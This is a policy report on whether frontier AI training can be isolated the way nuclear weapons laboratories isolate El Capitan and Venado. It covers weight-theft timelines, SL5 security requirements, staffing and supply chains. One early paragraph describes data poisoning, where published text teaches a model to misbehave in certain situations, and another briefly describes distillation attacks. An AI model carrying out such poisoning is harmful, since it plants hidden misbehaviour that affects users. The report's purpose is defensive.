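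Poisoned data is a more serious problem. An attacker can publish text that teaches a model to misbehave in certain situations, then wait for AI companies to collect it. A one-way link doesn't stop this, because the harmful text enters with everything else. A virus scanner wouldn't catch it either, since the text may look ordinary. Guidance from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists the data supply chain as a security risk for AI systems.

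Livermore makes each user responsible for the safety of the files they send, which is reasonable when the files are few and the user knows what they contain. A person reading 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need a million years to read a pretraining corpus of 36 trillion tokens. The company would have to use automatic filters, check samples, and test the finished model for odd behaviour.

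Data poisoning is also a problem at ordinary AI sites, so it is a reason to screen data carefully but has little bearing on whether to isolate the site. Isolation may even help slightly, because if all the data enters through one link, the company can keep an exact record of it and trace bad behaviour to its source. This is harder when programs fetch data from many places.

These machines also need software from outside, and a malicious package can do damage immediately. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of PyTorch, a widely used program for training AI models. In December 2022, attackers published a malicious package called torchtriton, which some versions of PyTorch installed. The package sent information from users' computers to a server on the internet. It could not have sent that information out from a machine with no outgoing connection, but a package written for sabotage could still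 have ruined a training run there.

The weapons laboratories have long maintained their own version of Linux, called TOSS, which they use on machines at all three sites. Livermore also planned to test El Capitan's updates on a small machine named Hetchy before installing them on the main system. An AI company could similarly keep an internal library of approved packages, but its engineers would get new tools later than their competitors. That delay would probably frustrate them more than it would the people who maintain a weapons code, because AI software changes so quickly.

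Reinforcement learning on live websites is the one input that a one-way link can't provide. To practise booking a flight or researching a question online, a model has to send requests and read the replies, and any connection that can carry requests out can also carry stolen data. Copies of websites could be sent in over the one-way link instead. Ten million pages of 2 megabytes each would total 20 TB and take under five hours to transfer. But a copied page doesn't respond as the real site would when the model searches or fills in a form, so engineers would have to build working imitations.

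That is already close to normal practice for programming and mathematics. Guo and Tomlinson note that developers often use isolated virtual machines to test and run code written by AI agents. For tasks that depend on the changing internet or on other people, imitations will probably be worse than the real versions, and it is unclear how much training on them would hurt a model. The company could do the training on the real versions at a less protected site, but it would have to send the weights there.

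### What has to come out

Results from El Capitan can stay in the laboratory's classified network zone. LLNL provides archive storage in each of its three network zones, so a designer can run a simulation, study it and store it for years in the same zone. Outside that zone, the government mainly needs a judgement about a weapon, which can fit in a short report. Scientists who want to publish their results can use Tuolumne, the smaller unclassified machine.

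An AI company earns nothing from a model whose answers stay inside. One option is to run the finished model at the isolated site and let only text out. Guo and Tomlinson suggest that high-security AI data centres could limit the speed of traffic through their gateways. For the 2-trillion-parameter model, the weights take up 4 TB at 16 bits each:

at 10 Gb/s: 4 × 10^12 ÷ (1.25 × 10^9) = 3,200 seconds, or 53 minutes

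at 1 megabit per second: 4 × 10^12 ÷ 125,000 = 32 million seconds, or about a year

A limit of 1 megabit per second would make the weights very slow to steal, though a thief who compressed them to 4 bits each would need only three months. At about 4 bytes of text per token, the connection could still carry 31,000 tokens of answers per second, which would be plenty for the company's own researchers. But a popular service that produced a trillion tokens a day would send out 4 TB of text daily, as much data as the weights. A speed limit that allowed such a service would give the weights little protection, and the company would have to inspect the traffic to make sure it contained only answers.

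Limiting the speed of outgoing data also doesn't protect the company's training methods, because a description of a better method might be a few thousand bytes long and could leave in a fraction of a second.

The other option is to let the weights out once the model is finished. This is technically simple because the weights fit on a few drives that staff can carry by hand, as they did to bring OpenAI's model weights into Los Alamos. A reviewer like Livermore's could confirm that a file was the approved set of weights, but couldn't tell by reading it what the model had learned.

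Once a model was released, its weights would be only as safe as the least protected site that served it to customers. The isolated training site would still protect unreleased models, old checkpoints and training methods. That protection could be valuable if the company kept its strongest models for internal use or waited many months before releasing them, but it would be much less valuable if the company released every model within weeks of training it.

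Customers can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In a distillation attack, a customer sends the model many automated questions and uses the answers to train a cheaper imitation. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging questions and answers to detect this. Isolating the training site would not stop the attack, because the attacker uses only the answers that the company sells.

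## AI models on classified NNSA machines

NNSA runs an OpenAI model on Venado, a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos. OpenAI delivered the weights by hand in 2025, and scientists at all three weapons laboratories can use the model for nuclear weapons research. Venado is good evidence that a finished frontier model can work on a closed network, but much weaker evidence that one can be trained there. It has only 2,560 GPUs, and the large training tests that Department of Energy researchers have published used unclassified machines. NNSA's next classified machine, Mission, will have a section for training AI models, but it will probably be very small compared with the AI companies' sites.

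### Running, adapting and pretraining on Venado

"AI on a classified network" can mean running a finished model, adapting it to new material, or pretraining a new one, and these need very different amounts of computing.

To run a model, a machine mainly needs enough memory to hold the weights. Each of Venado's GPUs has 96 gigabytes of memory, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026). The 2-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example has 4 terabytes of weights, which would take 42 GPUs to hold, plus a few more for working memory. Venado could hold dozens of copies of that model.

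Developers usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a much smaller collection of new text. A cheaper method leaves the weights unchanged. A search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the user's question before passing it to the model.

The table shows estimated fine-tuning and pretraining times on Venado. As before, the estimates assume that its GPUs, which are as fast as H100s, reach 35% of their 16-bit peak.

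| Task | Computation | Time on Venado |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model like DeepSeek-V3 on 10 billion tokens | 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 42 minutes |
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 43 days |
| Pretraining GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 9 months |
| Pretraining Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 18 years |

Ten billion tokens is about 40 gigabytes of text, which is probably more than most weapons scientists would want to teach a model at once. Venado is easily large enough to run or fine-tune a frontier model. It could also have pretrained a good 2024 model, but not a good 2026 one.

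### How OpenAI's model reached Los Alamos

OpenAI announced its agreement with the national laboratories on 30 January 2025, before it had settled on a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) says the company would work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado. The o-series models are reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Los Alamos National Laboratory said at the time that it would move Venado to a classified network and share it with Livermore and Sandia.

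In May 2025, OpenAI's representatives brought the weights in locked metal briefcases with an armed escort, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The escort was there because the files were valuable. The model was o3, which OpenAI had released to the public a month earlier. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its size, but even the 4 terabytes in the example above would fit on a single large drive.

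HPE built Venado in 2024 with 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, each of which joins a GPU to a CPU, and 920 chips with CPUs only. Vox gives its speed as about 10 exaflop/s, which looks like more than five times El Capitan's HPL score. That figure matches the GPUs' advertised peak with 8-bit numbers and skipped zeros:

2,560 × 3,958 teraflop/s ≈ 10.1 exaflop/s

Without skipped zeros and at 16 bits, the peak is about 2.5 exaflop/s, or one-seventeenth of El Capitan's.

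The exact date of the move to the classified network is unclear. Vox puts it in August 2025 and reports that scientists had already been using o3 for many kinds of research by then. A statement by NNSA (2025), dated 28 August, says the machine had moved "earlier this year". If Vox is right about the order, the model was on the machine before the move and went with it to the classified network. The move cut off several unclassified projects, and El Capitan's move would have done the same to any open science still running there.

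### What the laboratories use it for

Scientists use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use a chatbot. Gary Grider, the director of high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that it surprised him how quickly people came to depend on the model.

NNSA says Venado's classified work includes research on plutonium aging and safeguards against biological threats. More generally, the agency uses AI to analyse diagnostic data, plan experiments and improve how its facilities run. Mike Lang, who heads the laboratory's National Security AI Office, described more specific hopes to Vox, including an explosive that wouldn't go off if dropped and weapon components that are cheaper or safer to make. These are aims, and outsiders cannot check how much o3 has contributed to them.

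OpenAI kept some influence over how the laboratories use its model. It said it would support the nuclear security work with a "careful and selective review of use cases" and that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. This arrangement is a small precedent for AI company staff working inside a classified programme, though advising on a finished model takes far fewer people than training one.

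It is less clear whether the laboratories have also adapted o3. Vox describes the records of more than 1,000 past nuclear tests as training data for AI, which could mean fine-tuning o3, training a separate specialised model, or giving o3 the records as input. In its statement, NNSA mentions only running the model. Fine-tuning would be quick on Venado, as the table shows, but the laboratories would need OpenAI's permission and the right software.

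The laboratory would also presumably have to treat any model fine-tuned on weapons data as classified and keep it inside permanently, because a reviewer couldn't check the weights for secrets.

After the first year of the partnership, Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that the laboratories' use of the model on Venado had increased. The closed network makes it harder to keep up with new models, because someone has to bring each new set of weights to Venado and get it approved. NNSA has since gained an Amazon cloud service for classified AI work, which NNSA (2026) says will host its first projects under the Genesis Mission.

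Putting o3 on Venado protected the laboratories' data from outsiders but did little to protect the model from theft. OpenAI was also serving o3 to the public from ordinary data centres, which a thief could target instead of Los Alamos.

Bringing AI companies into the laboratories may also create new risks. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that much of the work around a classified system happens on less restricted networks, where staff prepare data and collaborate with partners. A spy looking for commercial AI secrets there could also find information related to nuclear weapons, and the government might mistake the theft for an attack on its nuclear systems. This concern applies mostly to shared unclassified systems. But a company that trained its models in isolation would need similar outer networks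 for its data and software, and attackers would probably try those first.

### Training on unclassified supercomputers

Department of Energy machines have trained AI models for years, and the published results are a better guide to what El Capitan could do than its peak speed is. The largest language-model tests ran on Frontier, at Oak Ridge. Frontier is used for unclassified research and resembles El Capitan, with AMD accelerators and the same kind of Slingshot network. Each of its accelerators appears to software as two GPUs, and the figures below count them that way.

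In late 2023, researchers at Oak Ridge tested the training of a model with 1 trillion parameters on 3,072 of Frontier's GPUs. They reached about 32% of peak speed, close to the 35% assumed in this report's estimates. A team led from the University of Maryland went much further in 2024 with AxoNN, its software for dividing a model among many chips. On 32,768 of Frontier's GPUs, it sustained 1.38 exaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic with a 320-billion-parameter model. The peak speed of those GPUs was:

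32,768 × 191.5 teraflop/s ≈ 6.3 exaflop/s

so the team reached 22% of it. On 6,144 H100s at Alps, a Swiss supercomputer, AxoNN sustained slightly more, 1.42 exaflop/s, with less than a fifth as many GPUs.

AxoNN's result suggests that 35% may be optimistic for a job that uses all of El Capitan. At 22%, a run the size of GPT-4 would take 24 days instead of 15, and one the size of Grok 4 would take more than a year and a half. Better software could recover some of the difference. El Capitan's chips are also newer than Frontier's and have more memory each, so a programmer could split a model across fewer of them.

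Both groups were measuring speed and stopped after a small number of training steps, so neither produced a finished model. Such a test shows whether the chips and network are fast enough, but not whether the job could keep running through weeks of hardware failures. Some of the AxoNN researchers later completed a run on Frontier, training a language model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens, and released the model in early 2025. DeepSeek-V3 had used more than 18 times as many tokens, with about ten times as many parameters active per token.

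Companies have also used Frontier. Atomic Canyon, which makes AI tools for the nuclear industry, decided to build its own model from scratch and said it needed a supercomputer to train on enough data, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, researchers worked on a science model with billions of parameters during Venado's first year, before the machine moved to the classified network. One of them told the laboratory that the aim was "a ChatGPT for science". This is the closest example to pretraining on a machine that later became classified, but the work was unclassified and the model was far below frontier scale.

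Much scientific AI work on these machines runs or adapts existing models rather than pretraining new ones. *Scalable Agentic Reasoning for Designing Biologics Targeting Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025) describes running a chemistry model on 256 nodes of Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory, to screen 22 billion compounds in 40 minutes. The same paper mentions MProt-DPO, a protein-design system that sustained over 1 exaflop/s in work on five supercomputers. Its method, direct preference optimization, adjusts a model's weights to make the better of two outputs more likely, so it counts as adaptation.

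The best-known AI job on El Capitan itself also ran a model. Livermore's ElMerFold predicts three-dimensional protein structures, and LLNL reports that it produced more than 2,400 per second. At that rate, the 11-hour job mentioned earlier would yield up to 95 million structures. Other researchers then used the predictions to train OpenFold3, a public protein-structure model. The job used two of El Capitan's unusual features, its shared CPU-GPU memory and its Rabbit flash storage. The job must have been unclassified, since its results were used to train a public model.

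El Capitan therefore generated training data at a very large scale, a useful capability for a weapons laboratory. NNSA could likewise use simulations to generate classified data and train a specialised model on it without bringing in much from outside. Such a model could be very valuable for weapons work and thousands of times cheaper to train than a frontier language model.

The Department of Energy is also adding unclassified machines mainly for AI. Lux, the first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, now runs on AMD chips at Oak Ridge (Amir 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). Congress has given the department $150 million through 2026 to work with industry on new AI models for science, according to CSIS. At the cost per H100-equivalent estimated earlier for Abilene's hardware, that would buy about 7,000 H100-equivalents, less than a sixth of El Capitan's total.

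### Has anyone pretrained a frontier model on a classified network?

As of 5 December 2026, there is no known public example of an AI model being trained on a classified NNSA machine. Published accounts of Venado from NNSA, Los Alamos and OpenAI describe a finished model, and the large training tests ran on open machines. But NNSA wouldn't necessarily announce a classified training run, so the lack of an announcement is by itself weak evidence that none has happened.

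The size of the machines is stronger evidence. El Capitan's classified production work was due to begin in September 2025, about 15 months ago. At 35% of peak speed, a training run the size of Grok 4's would have occupied the whole machine for a year of that time, leaving very little for the weapons simulations that Congress paid for. At AxoNN's 22% of peak, the run would not have finished yet. NNSA could have completed a run the size of GPT-4's in two to four weeks without anyone outside noticing, but a run of that size would no longer produce a frontier model.

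NNSA also has little reason to train a frontier model itself, because it can get a finished one from a company that has already paid for the training, as it did with o3, and adapt it to weapons work for a tiny fraction of the cost. This probably explains the absence of a classified frontier run better than any technical obstacle does. NNSA has never had to keep a classified pretraining job running on hundreds of thousands of chips, or let hundreds of AI researchers change their methods every week inside a closed network, so how to do either remains an open question for an AI company.

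### Mission and Vision

NNSA's next two large machines will be at Los Alamos. Mission will run only classified work and will replace Crossroads, the laboratory's current weapons supercomputer, which has no GPUs. Vision will run unclassified research and take over much of the work Venado did in its first year, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). HPE will build both machines with Nvidia's Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs if Congress funds them. The laboratory expects the two machines to have similar AI capabilities.

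Mission will have three sections with different hardware:

| Section | Processors | Main work | Planned delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlight | Rubin GPUs in racks of 72 | Running frontier AI models and agents, and some simulations | November 2026 |
| Sandstone | Rubin GPUs, four per node | Training AI models, and 3D simulations of moderate size | September 2027 |
| Ranger | Vera CPUs only | The largest and most complex 3D simulations | September 2027 |

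This is a large but incomplete shift towards AI for a weapons machine. Los Alamos is keeping a CPU section for its hardest simulations because they access memory irregularly and follow many different branches, which GPUs handle badly. NVIDIA says 2,300 standalone Vera CPUs are planned. Los Alamos expects each Ranger node to be more than three times as fast as a Crossroads node, with little change to the codes beyond recompiling them. Simulations that suit GPUs can use Sandstone, and Rubin has enough built-in double precision to run many of them without emulation.

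Mission's storage also has to serve both simulations and AI. It will use flash drives throughout, with Lustre for simulations and a second file system for the many small reads that AI programs make. The laboratory can divide the drives between the two file systems as demand changes.

Starlight is small. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) describes two racks, which would hold 144 GPUs. The laboratory's Mission newsletter lists a peak of 35 petaflop/s for each Rubin GPU at 8 bits, compared with 4 for Venado's, with skipped zeros in both cases. Starlight's computing power would then be:

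144 × 35 ÷ 4 ≈ 1,260 H100-equivalents

That is half as much as Venado. Starlight may run models better than this ratio suggests, because each Rubin GPU can also read its memory about five times as fast as one of Venado's GPUs. The 72 GPUs in a rack together have about 20 terabytes of memory, enough for several copies of a 2-trillion-parameter model. Starlight should be good at running a frontier model for the three laboratories' scientists, but it would be a poor choice for pretraining one.

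Sandstone is the more interesting section for the comparison with AI companies. The newsletter says that it will support the training of models with more than 500 billion parameters. That sounds like frontier pretraining, but it specifies only the size of the model and not the amount of text. By the 14-bytes-per-parameter rule used earlier for checkpoints, a 500-billion-parameter model's training state takes up 7 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of 25 Rubin GPUs. If all its parameters were active for each token, the computation would be:

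fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens: 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 3 × 10^22 FLOP

pretraining on 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Both jobs train a model with 500 billion parameters, but pretraining takes 1,500 times as much computing. A fairly small Sandstone could finish the smaller job in days or less. Whether NNSA could finish pretraining in a reasonable time depends on the number of GPUs, which isn't in the newsletter.

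The budget puts a rough upper limit on the machines' AI computing power. HPE (2025) says Mission and Vision are part of a $370 million investment by the Department of Energy. If the department spent all of it on AI hardware, at half the $21,000 per H100-equivalent estimated earlier for Abilene because newer chips tend to be better value, it would get about 35,000 H100-equivalents for both machines together, fewer than El Capitan has. The true number is probably much lower, since the money also has to pay for Ranger's CPUs, the storage and the networks. NNSA is changing the kind of chips it buys for weapons work, but it isn't trying to match the AI companies in quantity.

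NNSA and the laboratory expect the new machines to produce useful results much faster. According to the newsletter, Mission will cut the time from months to days, while NNSA (2026) says months to minutes. These are forecasts, since the laboratory had tested only early versions of the Vera CPU when the newsletter came out. In October 2025 the laboratory expected Mission to be in operation in 2027, but according to the newsletter, classified production is now due to start in March 2028, six months after the main delivery. If Epoch AI's projection holds, Meta's Hyperion site should by then have more than 100 times the upper limit for Mission and Vision combined.

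## Whether this kind of isolation can work at a gigawatt

An air gap does not slow down the computer behind it, and NNSA has run large weapons computers on closed networks for decades. An AI company could probably isolate a model's final training run on a gigawatt campus in much the same way, though it would need hundreds of vetted staff and a large stock of spare parts. Isolating the company's research as well would be much harder, because the researchers would have to work inside the closed network. A public chatbot can't run behind an air gap, because it has to receive customers' questions and send back answers.

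### The argument from precedent

An air gap cuts a computer off from outside networks without slowing it down. During training on a single campus, the chips exchange gradients over cables inside the site, so that traffic never has to leave. Pretraining needs no outside data once its text is in place. A site with 33 times El Capitan's computing power needs a longer fence and more guards, but isolation still doesn't slow its chips. On this view, El Capitan's small size doesn't weaken it as a precedent.

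NNSA also has a long record of moving supercomputers to classified networks. Livermore moved its Meiko machine in the 1990s, and *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work* (Johnston, 2013) reported the same move for Sequoia, a 20-petaflop/s IBM machine. Sierra and El Capitan followed, and by then the move was a standard project milestone. Livermore had to test El Capitan's hardware and software, document its plans for supporting users, and run at least three unclassified programs before certifying the machine as ready for the classified network.

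The argument is right about speed, but people, parts and software have to cross any boundary, and a larger site needs more of them. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) lists human presence, the flow of materials and connectivity among the design issues for an AI data centre that has to withstand a state attacker. NNSA has managed all of these for El Capitan's roughly 11,000 nodes. A site with 500,000 accelerators, four to a node, would have 125,000 nodes.

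An air gap can also fail. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks as an attack route. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and probably reached their isolated control computers on USB drives.

### What the strictest proposals require

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of the five levels of protection that RAND (2024) defined in *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviewing about 30 experts. A system at SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. An AI company at this level would keep its model weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve users. RAND expected training and some or all of the research to happen on that network. No more than 50 gigabytes of data could leave the network each month by any route, including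 disks and paper.

That limit would make the weights slow to steal. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief could make do with 4 bits per weight. At that size, the 2-trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples takes up 1 terabyte:

1,000 GB ÷ 50 GB per month = 20 months

RAND also warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, which would cut the time to five months.

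RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. The experts disagreed widely about what the top levels needed. Some thought Level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into draft requirements. Members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that worked with security staff from AI companies, published version 0.1 in March 2026. The requirements are meant to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

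The design has two layers. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any external network. Researchers work there, and so do AI models that run experiments. The network contains Weight Enclaves, which hold every system that needs direct access to the protected weights, including training and inference systems. Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run in an enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. Hardware limits how fast data can leave.

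*SL5 Standard* covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Starting with the slow measures makes sense because a company can't easily add shielding to a finished building or security circuits to a finished chip.

In draft SP 800-239, published by the US standards agency NIST in July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson divide both supercomputers and AI data centres into four zones, for computing, storage, management and outside access. They find the zones broadly similar, which supports the comparison with El Capitan. But the access zone handles much more at an AI site, where it receives customers' requests, brings in outside data and may share data with other systems. They conclude that this exposes it to greater threats.

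The draft mentions physical air gaps only as a requirement of some data rules. It leaves out the site perimeter, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff, which NIST plans to cover separately. These are most of what has to cross the boundary of an isolated site. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centres have no established security standards yet. The agenda of a NIST (2026) workshop lists "Can AI live in the Walled Garden?", a talk by Lowell Wofford of Amazon Web Services.

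### Staff and contractors

Anyone who logs in to El Capitan needs a Q clearance. LLNL (2024) requires on-site contractors to give at least three business days' notice before they enter a "Limited" security area, with an estimate of how long the job will take. To enter without an escort, the worker needs a personal clearance and the employer needs a facility clearance, which depends on a check for foreign ownership, control or influence.

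NNSA doesn't require a clearance for every repair. When NNSA was buying CTS-2, a family of smaller clusters for the three weapons laboratories, LLNL (2020) told bidders that repair staff would need only the standard badge for people without clearances. The rule for El Capitan may be stricter, but the CTS-2 rule suggests that NNSA can use outside technicians for some repairs, presumably with escorts wherever the work is classified.

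*SL5 Standard* is less flexible, requiring at least two authorized people present at all times in any area with access to protected information. Anyone without the highest of five internal clearance levels, including a supplier's technician, would need a continuous escort with that clearance.

A private company can't grant government clearances. As a substitute, Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version of the government's disclosure form, with interviews for the two highest levels and a new check every 13 months for the highest. They concede that private vetting is inherently limited, and they leave open whether it can be good enough without government involvement. They also haven't settled how to screen non-US citizens or how much employee monitoring is practical under California law. Both questions matter for AI companies, which recruit internationally and employ many of their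 researchers in California.

At Level 3 and above, RAND would allow no more than 50 people direct access to the weights on an isolated network. Some of its experts wanted a limit in the low tens, while others called that reduction unnecessary or unfeasible. A gigawatt site needs more than 50 people to operate, but they might not all need access to the weights. A technician replacing a chip under supervision, for example, has to touch the server but doesn't need to log in or read its files.

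Livermore also has long experience of security work and, by its own count, more than 9,000 employees. An AI company would have to build a guard force, a vetting office and secure working habits largely from scratch, or hire people who had learned this work at places like Livermore.

### Faults, inspections and spare parts

Meta's log from training Llama 3 gives a rough idea of how many repairs to expect. It recorded 220 faults in GPUs and their memory over about 2,424 GPU-years. At the same rate:

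El Capitan: 220 ÷ 2,424 × 44,544 ÷ 365 ≈ 11 faults a day

500,000 accelerators: 220 ÷ 2,424 × 500,000 ÷ 365 ≈ 124 faults a day

These are estimates, since neither machine uses the H100s that Meta had in 2024. Counting interruptions from all causes would roughly double both numbers. But staff can clear some faults without entering the hall, by resetting the chip from a console.

If half of the faults needed a replacement, and each replacement took two people two hours, including the security checks, the larger site would need 62 replacements a day, or about 250 hours of work. That would take 43 full-time technicians, or about 90 if every fault needed a replacement. Adding repairs to cables, switches, disks and pumps might bring the total to 100 or 200. A company with a $40 billion site could afford to vet that many people, and would have good reason to, because vetted colleagues would have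 to escort an unvetted technician all day.

Inspections could take far more labour. At SL5, RAND calls for staff to inspect every device on the isolated network meticulously and often, for example weekly, for drill holes, replaced cables and hidden electronics. The table is based on two inspectors spending 10 minutes together on each four-chip node.

| | El Capitan | Site with 500,000 accelerators |
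|---|---|---|
| Accelerator and memory faults per day | 11 | 124 |
| Replacements per day, if half need one | 5 or 6 | 62 |
| Full-time technicians for those replacements | 4 | 43 |
| Full-time inspectors for weekly checks | 93 | 1,040 |

A thousand inspectors might make the site less secure, because any of them could plant a device. The company could instead put tamper-evident seals on the racks, watch them with cameras and open only a sample each week. Thiergart and colleagues ask for something closer to this, with critical hardware inspected before first use and periodically afterwards. They also want security tests on a sample of accelerators before the company accepts a delivery. Sampling is a reasonable way to catch a fault or backdoor that affects a whole batch, but it could easily miss one altered chip among 500,000.

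Spare parts are mainly a matter of money. At 62 replacements a day, a three-month supply would be about 5,600 accelerators, or 1.1% of the site's total. They would cost around $300 million at the hardware price estimated earlier for Abilene.

Disposing of broken parts could cost more. A company would normally send a failed accelerator back to its manufacturer, but Livermore shredded Sierra's processors and system boards because they had handled weapons data. If an isolated AI site destroyed every accelerator it replaced, it would lose about 23,000 a year, worth around $1.2 billion when new. It could avoid much of that loss if the manufacturer could prove that a chip retained no secret data after losing power. That feature would also have to be requested years ahead.

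A long interruption in supply would be harder to plan for. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports a warning that China could delay shipments of generators, transformers and other parts needed to repair a sabotaged data centre. This is a reason to keep spares, but an ordinary site would have the same problem, so it doesn't count against isolation.

### Software updates

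Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory brings software in through its one-way link or on tape, and tests El Capitan's updates on a smaller machine first. It also replicates many of its computing resources in its separate network zones so that users have a similar experience in each. An isolated AI site would also need its own copies of everything from code libraries to manuals.

This kind of isolation is difficult because AI training uses a lot of software that changes often. At SL5, RAND wants all software to come from the company itself or from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community. It says popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail even the SL4 review because they depend on so many other packages. Securing or replacing them would take a very significant effort.

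Guo and Tomlinson describe small management processors on each server, whose software runs below the operating system and lets administrators check temperatures, restart the machine and install firmware remotely. These processors keep working whatever happens to the main system, so an attacker who controls one can be very hard to remove. An isolated site could still use them, but only from inside the site.

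Its suppliers couldn't log in to diagnose a fault either. RAND says the company should never connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix a problem, even if the whole system is down. Each idle day at a gigawatt site costs more than $20 million, so managers would be under great pressure to make exceptions. Keeping the suppliers' engineers permanently on site would help, as long as enough of them could pass the vetting.

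### Power and cooling controls

A gigawatt site has pumps, chillers, switchgear and possibly turbines, all with their own control computers. These computers don't need to share a network with the accelerators, but they can't be completely cut off, because the utility needs forecasts of the site's demand. The company could send the forecasts and sensor readings out through a one-way link and take instructions from the grid operator by telephone, if the site's equipment could handle emergencies automatically.

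Guo and Tomlinson note that an attack on the power or cooling can shut down a data centre. Thiergart and colleagues list the isolation of shared power and cooling as an open question for sites with several secure areas. Electrical equipment can also leak information, because a computer's power use and radio emissions vary with its calculations. *SL5 Standard* therefore calls for radio shielding around secure areas and special conditioning of their power supply.

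The draft *SL5 Standard* would also put the systems that process protected weights in shielded racks, which reduce radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion. At 72 accelerators per rack, 500,000 accelerators would need about 7,000 racks, each with openings for power cables and probably cooling pipes. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether full shielding is necessary. The draft would also prohibit windows except where safety codes require them. ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* reports that El Capitan's hall has a viewing window and that the unclassified Tuolumne stands next to the machine. The draft may therefore require more in some respects than the weapons laboratory does, and El Capitan is not evidence that those extra measures are practical at a gigawatt.

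### Links between buildings and sites

NNSA's classified network carries logins and files between laboratories. Government users and contractors can protect such links with encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency, but private companies can't normally get these devices. As a commercial alternative, Thiergart and colleagues propose using two encryption devices from different suppliers in series, so that a flaw in one wouldn't expose the traffic. This would let researchers in a secure office in San Francisco work on the SL5 Network.

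The rules for Weight Enclaves are stricter. Each enclave must stay within one facility, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. Cables that leave the secured area need hardened, alarmed conduits, even between neighbouring buildings and even if the data is encrypted. The draft therefore seems to allow an enclave to span several buildings on one campus. A gigawatt cluster needs that allowance, since New Carlisle has 18 buildings, while El Capitan occupies a single hall.

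To exchange large amounts of data between distant enclaves, the company would have to send encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could train a model together by reinforcement learning and exchange gradients this way once a day. For pretraining, a day is a very long interval. With the 7-second steps in the Llama 3 example:

86,400 seconds ÷ 7 ≈ 12,300 steps between exchanges

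In the test on three supercomputers described earlier, exchanging updates every 1,000 steps raised the prediction error by about 6%. An interval 12 times as long would probably raise it more, though nobody has published a test of this on a large model.

*SL5 Standard* leaves open whether any long-distance link can withstand a state attacker, even with several encryption devices. Guo and Tomlinson also warn that joining data centres exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers could intercept the traffic. Until this is settled, a company that wants SL5 for its training run should plan to keep the run on one campus. That is practical up to several gigawatts if Epoch AI is right about how large a single site can grow.

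### Isolating the final training run

The precedent is strongest for the final training run. The company could send its text and code in beforehand, and hundreds of trained staff could keep the hardware running. Engineers would still need to watch the run and fix problems, often at short notice. Under the *SL5 Standard*, they couldn't experiment with code inside the enclave, so they would have to reproduce each problem outside it, then test and sign the fix. At a gigawatt site, a few extra hours for each serious fault could cost many millions of dollars in total.

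Disconnecting an existing site from the internet wouldn't be enough to meet SL5. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's CPU for some of their protection, and commercial security designs don't cover physical attacks on the chip. Disconnection would still stop attackers from reaching the site over the internet, so a company could gain a lot from Livermore's kind of isolation years before it could meet every SL5 requirement.

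Commercial arrangements are another obstacle. Amazon owns the chips that Anthropic uses at New Carlisle, and several companies share Colossus 2. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way trust problem in which users want privacy for their data, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the site's operator has to guard against both. The weapons laboratories also share El Capitan, but they all work for NNSA. For a final run, the simplest solution is for one developer to rent whole buildings that have their own network and storage, and for the owner's staff to agree to be vetted by the developer.

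The company could isolate only as many buildings as the run needs, so that it loses less revenue from buildings sitting idle between runs. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that inference and continuing research appear to account for a growing share of spending. If so, the final run takes up a smaller share of a company's computing, and isolating it would disrupt less of the business.

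Isolating a final training run at a gigawatt is therefore feasible, but expensive and untested. It is worthwhile mainly for a company that holds back its finished models for months.

### Isolating research as well

Protecting only the final run leaves a company's methods exposed. A thief with enough chips who learned how to train a better model wouldn't need the weights. RAND points out that a model's architecture is much easier to steal than its weights, because an engineer can remember it and many employees need to know it.

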